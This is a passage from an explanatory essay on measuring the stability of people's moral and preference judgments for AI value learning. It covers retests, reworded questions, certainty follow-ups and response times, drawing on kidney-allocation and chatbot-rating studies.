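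Those figures overstate the effect somewhat, because people tended to accept alterations to answers they had been less sure of, and those answers may have been more likely to change anyway. It is fairer to compare all the altered answers, including the ones people corrected, with the unaltered ones, since the researchers chose at random which to alter. On a 100-point scale, the alteration moved people by about 13 points within minutes and about 5 points after a week. Among people who accepted an altered answer, those who had to give reasons for it moved about 10 points further at first than those who only read it out. A second experiment with 232 people replicated these findings. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), an earlier study with faces, also found that people came to like the swapped option more, but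 according to Strandberg and colleagues that effect was gone a week later.

### What an honest helper can learn from this

There are still good reasons to offer this help, though they don't show that it is harmless. These experiments used deception, and explaining what kidney dialysis involves is very different from lying about what Maya said. If Maya is forming her view as she answers, she also has no uninfluenced answer to protect. A single question on a screen may steer her as much as an interviewer would, without giving her a chance to object.

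An honest helper can misreport someone's view by accident. In the choice blindness experiments, researchers showed people a record with their answers reversed, and people came up with arguments for the reversed answers without being given any. Blair and colleagues' system does something similar whenever it guesses wrongly why someone called a clip respectful. A person who hasn't thought much about respect may accept the guess and then find reasons for it.

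An interviewer can reduce this risk by recording the person's first answer before helping and by showing them their own words instead of a paraphrase. Wu suggests asking people to state their criteria before they choose. If Maya writes down before seeing the patients that dependents matter most, her criteria can't be an excuse for a choice she has already made. They could still be a guess, so she should be free to revise them.

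Balanced arguments also help, but giving each side the same number of arguments doesn't guarantee balance, because one side's arguments may be weaker. It is better to have people who hold each view choose the arguments for it. A developer should not write both sides alone, particularly if one answer would make its product easier to build.

Even with these precautions, a particular helper might still steer people. To check for this, Li and colleagues compared people GPT-4 had interviewed with people who had written a paragraph alone. The two groups gave similar judgments on the test cases, which is reassuring, but the comparison could have missed substantial steering. With about 25 people writing paragraphs on each topic and 75 being interviewed, only a shift of more than 20 percentage points in the answers to a single question would stand out clearly from chance. The averages would also stay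 the same if the interviewer pushed some people one way and others the opposite way. And the interviews lasted only five minutes, so longer ones, or ones by more persuasive models, might have a larger effect.

A stronger test would randomly assign people to one of several helpers or to no helper, then ask everyone the same questions again some weeks later, without help. The helpers should differ in what they suggest and in what order. Each group would need about 400 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference between two groups whose answers are close to evenly split.

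| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Every group gives similar answers, with or without help | The help made little difference overall, though it may have moved individuals in opposite directions |
| Helped groups agree with one another but differ from the unhelped group | The information or the extra thought changed people's minds, or the helpers share a bias |
| Groups with different helpers give different answers | The helper influences the result |
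| Helped groups differ at first but match the unhelped group weeks later | The effect of the help was temporary |

If all the helpers are language models, they may well share biases, because developers train them on similar data in similar ways. At least one group should therefore have a human interviewer or written material from outside the company. Even an answer that lasts for weeks may not be the person's own, since 41% of the planted answers that people accepted were still in place after a week. Retests are therefore much more informative when they include a group that received no help, for comparison.

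If Maya's answer depends on which helper she got, the researcher should record that she could settle on either patient, along with the considerations that led her to each. This is more accurate than picking the helper whose results seem most sensible, which would replace Maya's view with the researcher's.

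## Asking again to find out whose answers are stable

Sara, Tom and Nina all answered "A" in the kidney survey, although Sara was sure, Tom was almost undecided and Nina had no view. If a researcher asks them again on several other days, which is called a *retest*, only Sara will keep choosing A. A simple way to score a retest is *response stability*, the share of repeats on which a person gives their most frequent answer. If Tom picks A on six days out of ten, his stability is 60%.

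### Building a retest

Repeating every question would double the cost of a survey, so researchers repeat only some. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, and at least 15 to 20 of them. In their example, a job with 10,000 ratings costs $5,000, and repeating 5% adds $250. But 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of one rater's consistency. If a rater's first and second answers disagree 20% of the time in the long run, 20 repeats could easily produce anywhere from one to seven disagreements.

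Repeating a random sample of items shows how reliable the whole dataset is. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which asks people what a robot should do in different scenarios, repeats 20 drawn at random from 1,800. To learn why people waver, researchers should repeat some easy items and some contested ones. People who change their answer to an easy item are probably not paying attention, while repeated contested items show how firm people's views are when the choice is hard.

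The repeats should be far enough apart that people don't answer from memory. *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions* (Schwarz, Revilla and Weber, 2020) repeated an early question at the end of a survey, about 20 minutes and 127 questions later. When asked to reproduce their first answer, 60% of people could, and the researchers estimated that 17% of these did so from memory. The rest presumably held the same opinion or guessed well. A distracting grammar task in between made no difference. Filling the gap with questions on a similar topic may work better. In a 1990 Dutch study that the paper reviews, memory effects disappeared after 24 minutes when the questions in between were on a similar topic, but only after 80 minutes when they weren't.

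In *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) asked people about their earlier answers four months later. Those who said they remembered their answer picked the same point on an 11-point scale 34% of the time, compared with 27% for those who said they didn't, so memory had little effect by then. People were better at reproducing answers at the ends of the scale, at least for beliefs and attitudes. Retesting too soon could therefore make extreme opinions look firmer than they are. But after four months, some people will have changed their minds for good reasons. For kidney choices, a gap of a few days with dozens of similar pairs in between seems a reasonable compromise.

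Researchers can also make repeats harder to recognise by rearranging the details. Boerstler and colleagues reordered the patients' features and swapped the patients' sides. Without the swap, someone who always clicks the patient on the left would look perfectly stable.

### Adding reworded versions

Repeating a question can't expose a bias in its wording, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend writing a second version of some questions, with different wording but the same meaning. "Is this response helpful?" could become "Does this response assist the user effectively?" Changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" wouldn't work, because it adds a requirement. It can be hard to tell whether two versions are equivalent. For example, Ghafouri and colleagues treat "harmful" and "dangerous" as equivalent, although a rater could reasonably find an insult harmful but not dangerous.

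The cheapest design gives each version of the question to a different group and compares the average answers. This shows whether the wording changes the average, but individual shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. Finding out who is affected requires asking each person both versions, in separate sessions.

The researcher also needs to repeat some questions with identical wording. Suppose 25% of people change their answer when a question is reworded, and 15% change it when the wording stays the same. The new wording then probably accounts for only about ten percentage points. Without the identical repeats, the researcher might attribute all 25 points to the wording.

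### Kidney choices over ten sessions

Boerstler and colleagues asked people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, six pairs came up twice in every session, three designed to be easy and three designed to divide people. They analysed the 52 participants, out of 82 recruited, who answered at least half of the questions.

Average stability was 99.0% to 99.6% on the easy pairs and 85.8% to 87.9% on the contested ones. It was 86.4% for the pair in which patient A has a dependent and patient B would gain ten more years of life. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. Individual scores on the contested pairs ranged from 50% to 100%.

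To interpret these scores, it helps to know how someone with no preference would do. The lowest possible score is 50%, but a person who tosses a coin usually scores higher, because their "most frequent answer" is whichever side happened to come up more. In ten tosses, the more common side comes up 6.2 times on average, so a coin-tosser looks about 62% stable. The fewer the repeats, the more stable they look:

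| Times the question comes up | Average stability of someone answering at random |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 6 | 66% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 20 | 59% |

Like Jenke and King's 23%, an average of 86% could come from a mix of people who never waver and people who answer at random, or from everyone wavering equally. The spread of individual scores helps tell these apart. If two thirds of people never wavered and the rest answered at random, the standard deviation would be about 20 percentage points. If everyone gave their usual answer 86% of the time, it would be 8 to 11, depending on how many sessions people completed. For the pair above, it was 14. People therefore seem to differ by degree, rather than dividing neatly into those with a view and those without, which is what Converse had supposed.

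People don't seem to have changed their answers because they were rushing. Stability was 93.1% across all answers to the repeated pairs and 92.1% among those that took at least nine seconds. People who departed from their usual answer on a contested pair had generally spent longer on it. Accidental choices were also uncommon. People were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain much either, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five features, as the contested pairs did.

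The best explanation was that some choices were close calls. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature, then added up the weights to score each patient. On the contested pairs, people were more stable when their scores for the two patients were further apart (rank correlation 0.54). This result is partly circular, because the answers to the repeated pairs were among those used to estimate the weights. If someone wavered on a pair, that alone would tend to bring their scores for its two patients closer together.

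The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed 80% of the time. Models of two different people, each fitted to all of that person's sessions, agreed 73% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the single-session models were fitted to fewer answers and were less precise. When the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions of the same simulated person still agreed only 89% of the time. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions could therefore come from fitting models to so few answers.

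### A larger study with four groups of people

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar experiment with up to five sessions. The kidney patients differed on as many as eight features. Two of the repeated pairs were lopsided, with seven features favouring one patient and one favouring the other. In the rest, equal numbers of features favoured each patient. People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and least often on the lopsided pairs.

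This study avoided the circularity in the earlier one by estimating people's weights only from pairs that weren't repeated. Answers were still less stable on close calls. People who took more features into account also gave less stable answers, as did those who took longer to answer.

The researchers analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. People who return for a third session and pass every attention check are probably more careful than average, so the true rate of wavering may be higher than the measured rate. The same is true of the people who stayed in the study by Boerstler and colleagues.

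Keswani and colleagues then divided people by how stable their answers to the repeated pairs were and, separately, by how well models of their different sessions agreed.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models of different sessions | People | How their choices changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started with a simple approach and simplified it further |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with a more complex approach and simplified it |
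| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features but changed how much each one counted |

Both dividing lines were at the median, so about half of the participants would count as unstable however steady the group was overall. The labels compare participants with one another and don't mean that 153 people lacked real preferences.

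The groups did differ in how well AI models could predict their answers. The researchers trained models on 80% of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. With a neural network based on the Bradley-Terry formula, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the last group than for the first. With GPT-2, a small language model trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. GPT-2 did worse than the first model for all four groups, so its smaller gap doesn't mean it was better at predicting people with unstable answers.

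### How instability limits accuracy

Some of those errors are unavoidable. Suppose that people have a usual answer to every question and depart from it with probability e each time, independently of what they said before. Two answers disagree when exactly one of them departs from the usual answer, which happens with probability 2e(1 - e). If 20% of repeated answers disagree, then:

2e(1 - e) = 0.20, so e = (1 - √0.6)/2 ≈ 0.113

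Even a model that knew everyone's usual answer would mispredict about 11% of their individual answers. Its accuracy could not go much above 89%.

This assumes that everyone is equally likely to err on every question, which is the most favourable case. Suppose instead that people choose at random between two answers on 40% of questions and always give the same answer on the other 60%. Repeated answers would still disagree 20% of the time, but even the best possible model would be wrong on half of the random answers, which limits its accuracy to 80%. A developer who knows only that 20% of repeated answers disagree can't tell where the limit falls between 80% and 89%. If people remembered some of their earlier answers, the limit could be even lower.

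The 6% to 20% that Keswani and colleagues report is how often people depart from their usual answer, not how often two of their answers disagree. On a pair where people depart from their usual answer 20% of the time, two of their answers disagree 32% of the time, and the limit on accuracy is 80%.

Judgments of chatbot replies may be no steadier. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of replies and repeated 75 of their comparisons three days later. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. If the other 32% were all reversals, and everyone erred equally often, the limit on accuracy would again be 80%. But people could also answer "about the same", so some changes may have been from a preference to a tie.

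A developer who sees a model stuck at 85% accuracy might therefore be trying to fix errors that no model could avoid. It would be better to ask each person every test question several times and compare the model's predictions with their most common answers. If people depart from their usual answer 11% of the time, the majority of three answers matches it about 96% of the time, so a good model could score higher. The limit applies to predicting individual answers, not necessarily to recovering people's values from those answers with a more elaborate model of their errors.

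### When a changed answer is moral learning

Maya chose patient A on Monday and patient B on Tuesday. If she spent Monday night thinking about what ten more years of life would mean to someone, Tuesday's answer might be the better one, and a system that averaged the two would ignore what she had learned. Keswani and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow *legitimate* changes, such as those from reflection, and ignore changes caused by tiredness or inattention.

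It is hard to tell from choices alone why some people came to rely on fewer features and others did not. The people in the first two groups, who used fewer features as the sessions went on, may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the system should learn from their later answers. Or they may have got tired of reading eight features per patient, in which case their earlier answers are better evidence. The people who kept using many features may not have formed a view yet, or they may think that a decision about someone's life deserves a fresh look each time.

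The order of a person's answers gives some evidence about why they vary. Someone who has changed their mind should switch once and stay with the new answer, while someone who is wavering should go back and forth. But five sessions are too few to be sure, because someone who answered by tossing a coin would switch exactly once 25% of the time. Over ten sessions, this would happen only about 2% of the time.

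Another clue that someone's views are changing is that a model of their answers becomes less accurate over time. If their answers only vary randomly around a fixed view, a model trained on their first session should predict the fifth about as well as the second. Keswani and colleagues trained models on each of four sessions and found that, for the least stable group, errors increased with time since training for three of those sessions. This suggests that these people's views were changing, although growing carelessness would also make later answers harder to predict.

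Developers can give more weight to recent answers if people are learning, or use training methods that tolerate random errors if they aren't. But they have to know which case applies, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that this requires asking people for their reasons. An interviewer could show Maya both of her answers and ask whether anything had changed her mind. She might invent a reason for the switch, as people did in the choice blindness experiments, so it would help if she had written down a reason each time she answered.

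Some people also waver because they think the two patients have equally strong claims. Boerstler and colleagues point out that such a person may have a stable way of deciding. But the result still matters to the patients, and a system that copies the person's most recent choice would treat a toss-up as a reason to save one patient over the other.

### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues go further and try to work out why each unstable answer changed. They distinguish four kinds of response, which they think developers should treat differently. To illustrate them, they searched PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, and found 44 cases where one person had rated the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

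| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Suggested treatment | Cases out of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference at all | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A preference formed on the spot | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Inattention or a misunderstood task | Fix the task or screen the raters | 4 |
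| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may still be unsettled | Use it for training | 1 |

One rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100, which counts as a non-attitude. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers call this a constructed preference, because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. When a chatbot repeated the user's message, someone rated the reply 47 and later 1, which suggests that they hadn't read it properly the first time.

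These examples show that some ratings are very unreliable, but the counts don't show how common each kind is. The researchers looked only at ratings that differed by 15 points or more, which excluded steady ratings. That also explains why only one case counts as a genuine preference.

PRISM wasn't designed as a retest either. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people start conversations with chatbots and rate up to four replies together, using a slider that didn't show the number. The same greeting might get a lower score next to a friendlier one, and the hidden number makes it harder to give the same rating twice. Neither easily explains a jump from 10 to 100.

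A bigger problem is that the researchers assigned cases to kinds largely by judging their content. They reasoned that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes, and none of the cases about values or matters of opinion. They then treated the strong link between content and kind as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but their reasoning would produce that link whatever the raters were thinking. By the same reasoning, Nina's random answers about kidney patients would count as constructed preferences, because other people have views about who should get a kidney. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical.

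The paper's evidence on rewording comes from another dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. The researchers found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of the cases where a person rated both requests in a pair, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But nobody rated an identical request twice, so there is no way to tell how many of these gaps come from the wording.

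In four more pairs, a single researcher decided which request was more harmful, and people counted as inconsistent if they rated the other one more than 15 points higher. In one of these pairs, both requests ask for the same information, and one adds that the purpose is to avoid the risks. The researcher judged that version less harmful, but a suspicious rater could think the stated purpose is an excuse.

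### The claim that one harm label in five flips

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of the majority harm verdicts in PluriHarms. They grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy, and divided how much each person's ratings varied within a theme by how much that person's ratings varied across requests picked at random. A low ratio counts as consistent. If they are right, a developer who ignores stability could be training on many wrong labels, though the result doesn't depend on anyone changing an answer.

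Requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and a good rater should notice the difference. Suppose two people rate ten requests. Both give 0 to five harmless ones. The other five are on the same theme and become steadily more harmful.

| Rater | Ratings of the five requests on one theme | Inconsistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80, 90, 95, 100, 100 | 0.03 |
| Lenient | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 0.88 |

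Both raters could repeat their own ratings exactly next week. The strict one looks far more consistent only because the scale stops at 100. If this happens often, removing the "inconsistent" half of the raters removes mostly lenient people, which makes more requests look harmful.

The 18.6% is also hard to reproduce from the paper's counts. The verdict flipped for 17 requests when the researchers kept only the more consistent half, and for 11 when they kept only the less consistent half. Seventeen of 150 requests is about 11%. The published figure matches the two counts added together, 28 of 150, though the researchers may instead have been working with fewer requests.

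Even 11% would be too high for most datasets, because Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) chose many borderline requests for *PluriHarms* to study disagreement, and verdicts on such requests flip easily. A fairer test would remove the same number of raters at random and count how many verdicts flip. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering raters this way produces better AI models.

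Screening raters by background is unlikely to work, because age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the differences in raters' measured inconsistency. A developer who wants to know which raters are stable will probably have to ask them again.

### Using the results without silencing people who are torn

Some researchers already act on the results of retests. *RobotEQ 3.0* weights each participant's answers by their consistency on the 20 repeated scenarios, so a person who scores 90% counts one and a half times as much as a person who scores 60%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* leaves out weak preferences when it tests models. In its retest, people chose the same reply again in 73.9% of the comparisons where they had first said it was "much better", and in 58.6% of those where they had said "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, that gap could be due to chance.

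Both approaches reduce noise, but they also change which judgments count. A test that leaves out weak preferences can't show how a model handles close calls. Weighting people by their consistency gives more influence to those who find the questions easy. On kidney allocation, people who look only at age could count for more than those who try to balance age against dependents and waiting time.

A developer can reduce this problem by scoring easy and contested pairs separately. In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, almost everyone gave stable answers on the easy pairs, so a person who changes their answers on those is probably careless, and dropping their data loses little. Someone who changes their answers only on the contested pairs is paying attention and finds the choice hard. Their answers should stay in the data, with a record of how often they changed.

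## Asking people how sure they are, and timing their answers

Retests show whose answers are stable, but people have to come back on other days and answer the same questions again. In a single session, a survey can ask people how sure they are, which takes one extra click, and record how long they take to answer, with no extra effort from them. Either measure would be useful if it could separate Sara, who is sure about the kidney patients, from Tom, who is almost undecided, and Nina, who has no view.

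### Recoding an unsure "yes" as "no"

Environmental economists have used *certainty follow-ups* since the 1990s. A survey might ask whether someone would pay $50 to protect a rare owl and then how certain they are of that answer, from 1 to 10. Many economists suspect that an unsure "yes" would become a "no" if the person actually had to pay. To reduce this hypothetical bias, they pick a cutoff, recode every "yes" with a certainty below it as "no", and estimate the average value again.

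*Preference uncertainty in contingent valuation* (Akter, Bennett and Akhter, 2008) compared the results of such recoding across studies. Two of them, by Loomis and Ekstrand and by Samnaliev and colleagues, were mail surveys of about 1,600 Americans, and both tried two cutoffs. The table sets each original estimate to $100.

| What people would pay for | Counting every "yes" | Counting "yes" at 8 or above | Counting "yes" only at 10 |
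|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the Mexican spotted owl | $100 | $46 | $14 |
| Access to public land | $100 | $61 | $39 |

The owl's estimated value is more than three times as high with a cutoff of 8 as with a cutoff of 10, although both columns use the same answers.

Turning "yes" into "no" can only lower an estimate, even if every "yes" was sincere, so the lower figures don't show that recoding removed a bias. A method that adjusts both answers for uncertainty often raises the estimate instead. It counts a "yes" from someone who is 80% sure as 0.8 of a "yes", and a "no" from someone equally sure as 0.2 of a "yes". Suppose 10 of 100 people agree to pay a high price, 90 refuse, and all are 80% sure. Support rises from 10% to (10 × 0.8) + (90 × 0.2) = 26%. In the three studies that used this method, the estimated value rose by 27% to 197%.

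Researchers can choose a cutoff by finding the one at which survey answers match real payments. Akter and colleagues list four studies that did this with the numerical scale. The cutoff was 10 for donations to remove roads near the Grand Canyon, 8 for donations to a wind power programme, 7 for sign-ups to a green electricity programme, and 6 in another study of sign-ups. Akter and colleagues concluded that researchers had no agreed cutoff.

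People use number scales differently, and a number scale for certainty also asks people who don't know what they want to report exactly how unsure they are. Verbal scales avoid false precision, but people can disagree about what "probably" means. In an experiment with boxes of chocolates, fewer people said they were "absolutely sure" they would buy one than actually bought one, so counting only those answers would have overcorrected for people overstating their willingness to buy.

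Certainty scores may also reflect how strongly people feel about a programme, not only how well they know their preferences. Loomis and Ekstrand's respondents were surer when the price was very low or very high, and when they already knew about the owl, as one would expect. But in the wind power study, people who liked the programme were surer of their answers, and in the public land study, people who objected to access fees on principle were surer when they refused to pay. A cutoff could therefore favour people with strong feelings about the programme, whether or not they had thought about the price.

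More recent reviews are more favourable. In *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys*, Loomis (2014) counted ten estimates that researchers had compared with real payments. Recoding eliminated the gap between stated and real payments in six, reduced it in two and overcorrected in two. Scripts that warn people about overstating eliminated it in only three of eight. A later meta-analysis by Penn and Hu (2023), *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, also found certainty follow-ups more effective than warnings, and found that numerical and verbal scales can work equally well. It found strong evidence that recoding can remove the whole gap or overcorrect. The result may depend on how researchers ask for the value and collect the data, so a cutoff that works in one survey may not suit another.

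When there are no real payments to compare against, Loomis recommends reporting results for several cutoffs, such as 6 to 9. If a project is worth its cost even at the strictest cutoff, the choice of cutoff doesn't affect the decision. A cutoff of 10 divides the estimate for the owl by seven. This looks excessive, because the typical stated amount in the meta-analyses Loomis reviews was between 1.35 and about 3 times the real payment.

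### What a match with real payments proves

Suppose a cutoff of 8 makes survey answers match donations exactly. The recoded survey would then predict donations, but Carson and Groves pointed out that donations can understate what a project is worth to people. Loomis warns that a cutoff chosen to match donations could therefore push the estimate below people's true values.

Stated amounts can also be too low. Loomis and two co-authors found that hunters' survey answers put the value of deer and elk licences about 50% below what their purchases at different prices implied. The hunters may have worried that a high answer would lead to higher fees. Recoding their unsure "yes" answers as "no" would have widened the gap. Penn and Hu accept that even a real-money transaction may not reflect a person's actual demand.

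Matching totals also doesn't show that the researcher has identified the right people. In field studies, researchers usually put the hypothetical question to one group and ask another group for real money. If 40% of the first group say yes and 20% of the second pay, a cutoff that removes half of the "yes" answers makes the percentages match. But it could remove some people who would have paid and keep some who wouldn't have. An economist who only needs an average may not mind, but a system that learns why people want things would draw the wrong conclusions about both the people wrongly removed and those wrongly kept.

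The method also relies on "no" being a natural fallback, since people who don't pay keep their money. The kidney question has no such fallback. Recoding Tom's hesitant "A" as "B" would reverse his weak preference, and treating it as a tie would discard it.

### How unsure people drift towards the middle

More recently, economists have instead asked about certainty to explain how doubt changes people's decisions. *Cognitive uncertainty* is a person's own doubt about which choice is best for them. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) asked people how much a lottery ticket was worth to them, and then how certain they were, as a percentage, that its true value to them was within a one-dollar range around their answer. People expressed some doubt about more than 80% of these decisions. Those who expressed more doubt also gave more variable answers when the same problem came up again,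 so the certainty question captures some of what a retest measures.

In their model, people can't look up the best answer. They work out a rough estimate and combine it with the middling answer they would give if they hadn't thought about the problem:

answer = w × own estimate + (1 - w) × middle answer

The weight w is between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the person's estimate is less reliable. Suppose someone rates how harmful two chatbot replies are on a 100-point scale. With enough thought, they would rate one 90 and the other 10. If their middle answer is 50 and w is 0.5, they will give ratings of about 70 and 30.

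Random errors in raters' estimates average out over many ratings, but the drift towards 50 doesn't. A thousand equally unsure raters would still average 70 for the more harmful reply and 30 for the less harmful one, so the first would look too safe and the second too dangerous. Being unsure can therefore create bias as well as noise, pulling ratings down when the right answer is above 50 and up when it is below.

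Enke and Graeber found this pattern in how people valued lotteries and judged probabilities. Less certain people reacted less to the odds, as if unlikely prizes were more likely than they were and likely prizes were less likely. People who reported no doubt about a lottery showed almost none of this distortion, which many economists had attributed to taste. When the researchers made the problems harder, for example by writing the odds as algebraic expressions, people became less certain and their answers moved further towards the middle.

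In *Behavioral Attenuation*, Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens more widely. They ran 30 experiments with 8,200 participants, on topics that included saving, effort at work, fairness and voting. Each experiment varied one relevant fact, such as the wage for a task, and measured how much people's decisions changed. In 28 of the 30, decisions changed less when people were less sure. On average, the change was a third smaller for people who thought there was a 50% chance they had missed their best decision than for people who thought there was no chance. For example, if a pay rise led someone with no doubts to do 30 more tasks, it would lead someone with that much doubt to do about 20 more.

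Careless participants can't explain most of this effect. It shrank by three quarters when the researchers compared only how unsure different people were overall, which suggests that much of it comes from the same person being more certain about some problems than others. Raising the payments tenfold made little difference. In eight experiments with a known correct answer, people also responded less than they should have.

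A weak response to a fact is ambiguous. Suppose a respondent rates how strong a patient's claim to a kidney is, and the rating barely rises when the transplant would add twenty years of life instead of ten. The respondent may think the extra years matter little, or may think they matter a great deal but not know how to convert them into points. A value-learning system that uses only the ratings would infer the same low weight in both cases. It could then conclude that a group who find the question difficult care less about length of life than a group who find it easy.

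Enke and colleagues studied facts that ought to affect a decision, so their result doesn't explain framing effects. Their tasks also mostly varied a single number, whereas kidney patients differ in several ways at once. Contrary to their result, *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) found that less confident people responded more strongly to changes in the problem in experiments on choices between lotteries, although the usual pattern appeared when no risk was involved.

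### What people mean when they say they are unsure

Bernheim and colleagues also question what the certainty scores mean. Some economists treat low confidence as a sign that a choice was a mistake, and a developer might want to discard unsure answers for the same reason. That makes sense only if people who say they are unsure believe they may have chosen badly.

Bernheim and colleagues had 600 people choose between pairs of lotteries, some of which paid a sure amount, and rate their confidence. The participants later rated eight possible reasons for any lack of confidence. Four reasons, such as misunderstanding the options or relying on a doubtful shortcut, implied that the decision could have been better. The other four, such as finding the options nearly equal or seeing more than one right way to think about what they wanted, did not.

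For risky choices, people gave a top rating to a reason that implied a flawed decision 22% of the time, and to a reason that didn't 87% of the time. (The figures add up to more than 100% because of ties.) The most common top reason, in 50% of cases, was that they couldn't know what their chosen option would pay. Many people thus seem to have understood "How confident are you?" as a question about their luck. When the researchers repeated the study with 349 people and the more precise wording that Enke and his co-authors use, the figures were 38% for reasons that implied a flaw and 81% for reasons that didn't.

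In *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, Enke and Graeber (2026) reply that the most popular reason for being unsure, that people can't know what they will get, has two meanings. People who give this reason may only be reporting that the outcome is uncertain, or they may mean that this uncertainty makes it hard to decide which option they prefer, which is what the question is supposed to measure. Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people and asked those who gave this reason which they had meant. Where it was the top reason, 74% chose the second meaning.

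In one large dataset, people faced the same lottery problem five times. They were more likely to contradict themselves when the lottery's possible payouts were more spread out, so an uncertain outcome seems to make choosing harder.

The reply makes widespread misreading unlikely, but its follow-up question doesn't settle the matter. It offered only two answers, and people who hadn't considered the distinction before might have picked the one that favours Enke and Graeber because it sounds more thoughtful. Taken at face value, the results suggest that people misread the original question in about one in eight of all the cases where they expressed doubt.

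The two sides largely agree about using certainty scores to detect mistakes. People can be sure of a wrong answer or unsure of a right one, and Enke and Graeber say that cognitive uncertainty doesn't reliably identify mistakes. They also say they should have been clearer about this in earlier work.

Discarding unsure answers can also distort the results. In Bernheim and colleagues' main experiment, people chose the safe option in 78% of the choices they were at least 50% confident about, but in only 43% of the rest. A researcher who kept only the confident choices would conclude that people are more cautious than their choices as a whole suggest. Similarly, if people who choose patient B in a kidney survey tend to be less sure than people who choose patient A, discarding unsure answers would shift the results towards A.

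A kidney survey should also make clear what people are rating. "How sure are you?" could refer to whether the transplant will succeed, which patient has the stronger claim, or whether the respondent has thought about it enough. The survey could ask how sure people are that patient A has the stronger claim, given only the facts on the screen, and then ask anyone who is unsure to pick a reason. Researchers could then distinguish people who find the patients nearly equal, which is information about their values, from people who didn't understand the description.

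### What response times add to choices

Researchers can time people's answers without asking them to interpret a question about how sure they are. Psychologists have long known that people take longer to decide between closely matched options, even when judging which of two numbers is larger. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) use this pattern to solve a problem with inferring preferences from inconsistent choices.

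Suppose Maya answers the same kidney question 100 times, choosing patient A 60 times and patient B 40 times. Each time she chooses A, she values A more by 1, and each time she chooses B, she values B more by 4. The average difference, A minus B, is (0.6 × 1) - (0.4 × 4) = -1, so she values B more on average even though she usually chooses A. The Bradley-Terry formula rules this out by assuming that her errors are equally likely to favour either patient. Choices alone can't test that assumption, because nobody can observe the values behind them.

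If a stronger lean produces a faster answer, Maya's "B" answers in this example should be quick and her "A" answers slow, so response times provide a test. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the researcher can conclude that she values A at least as much as B if she gave at least as many "A" answers as "B" answers within every time limit. The table shows two possible outcomes for her 100 answers.

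| Answers within | If her "B" answers are slow | If her "B" answers are quick |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 20 "A", 5 "B" | 5 "A", 25 "B" |
| 6 seconds | 45 "A", 20 "B" | 30 "A", 35 "B" |
| Any time | 60 "A", 40 "B" | 60 "A", 40 "B" |

In the first case, "A" is ahead at every time limit. Since faster answers come from stronger leans, Maya leans towards A by any given amount at least as often as she leans towards B by that amount. Her average lean therefore can't be towards B, however her errors are distributed. In the second case, "B" is ahead at first, so the test is inconclusive and doesn't show that she prefers B.

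Response times can also reveal preferences between options that a person never compared. If Maya usually chooses a third patient, C, over A but does so slowly, and chooses C over B quickly, then A is probably closer to C in her ranking and therefore above B. This inference requires errors to be symmetric. Comparing average times can give the wrong answer, so the inference also requires using a particular point in the distribution of her response times. That point depends on how often she chooses C.

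The method still assumes that Maya has an average value to find, which someone who thinks she constructs her preferences would dispute. It also needs each person to answer the same question many times. Researchers can instead pool answers from many people, as *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) does to infer the preferences of groups from surveys. But pooling can make a fast reader look like someone with strong opinions.

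### Response times in preference learning for AI

AI researchers have begun to use response times to learn people's preferences from fewer comparisons. Shen Li and colleagues (2024) found that a system choosing which comparisons to show people needed much less data when it also used their response times. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) builds on this work by using response times as well as choices to train reward models, and points out that response times take almost no extra effort to collect. Its training objective is designed to keep small errors in the model of response times from biasing the learned values. *ResponseRank* (2025) is another attempt to train reward models on how strong people's preferences are.

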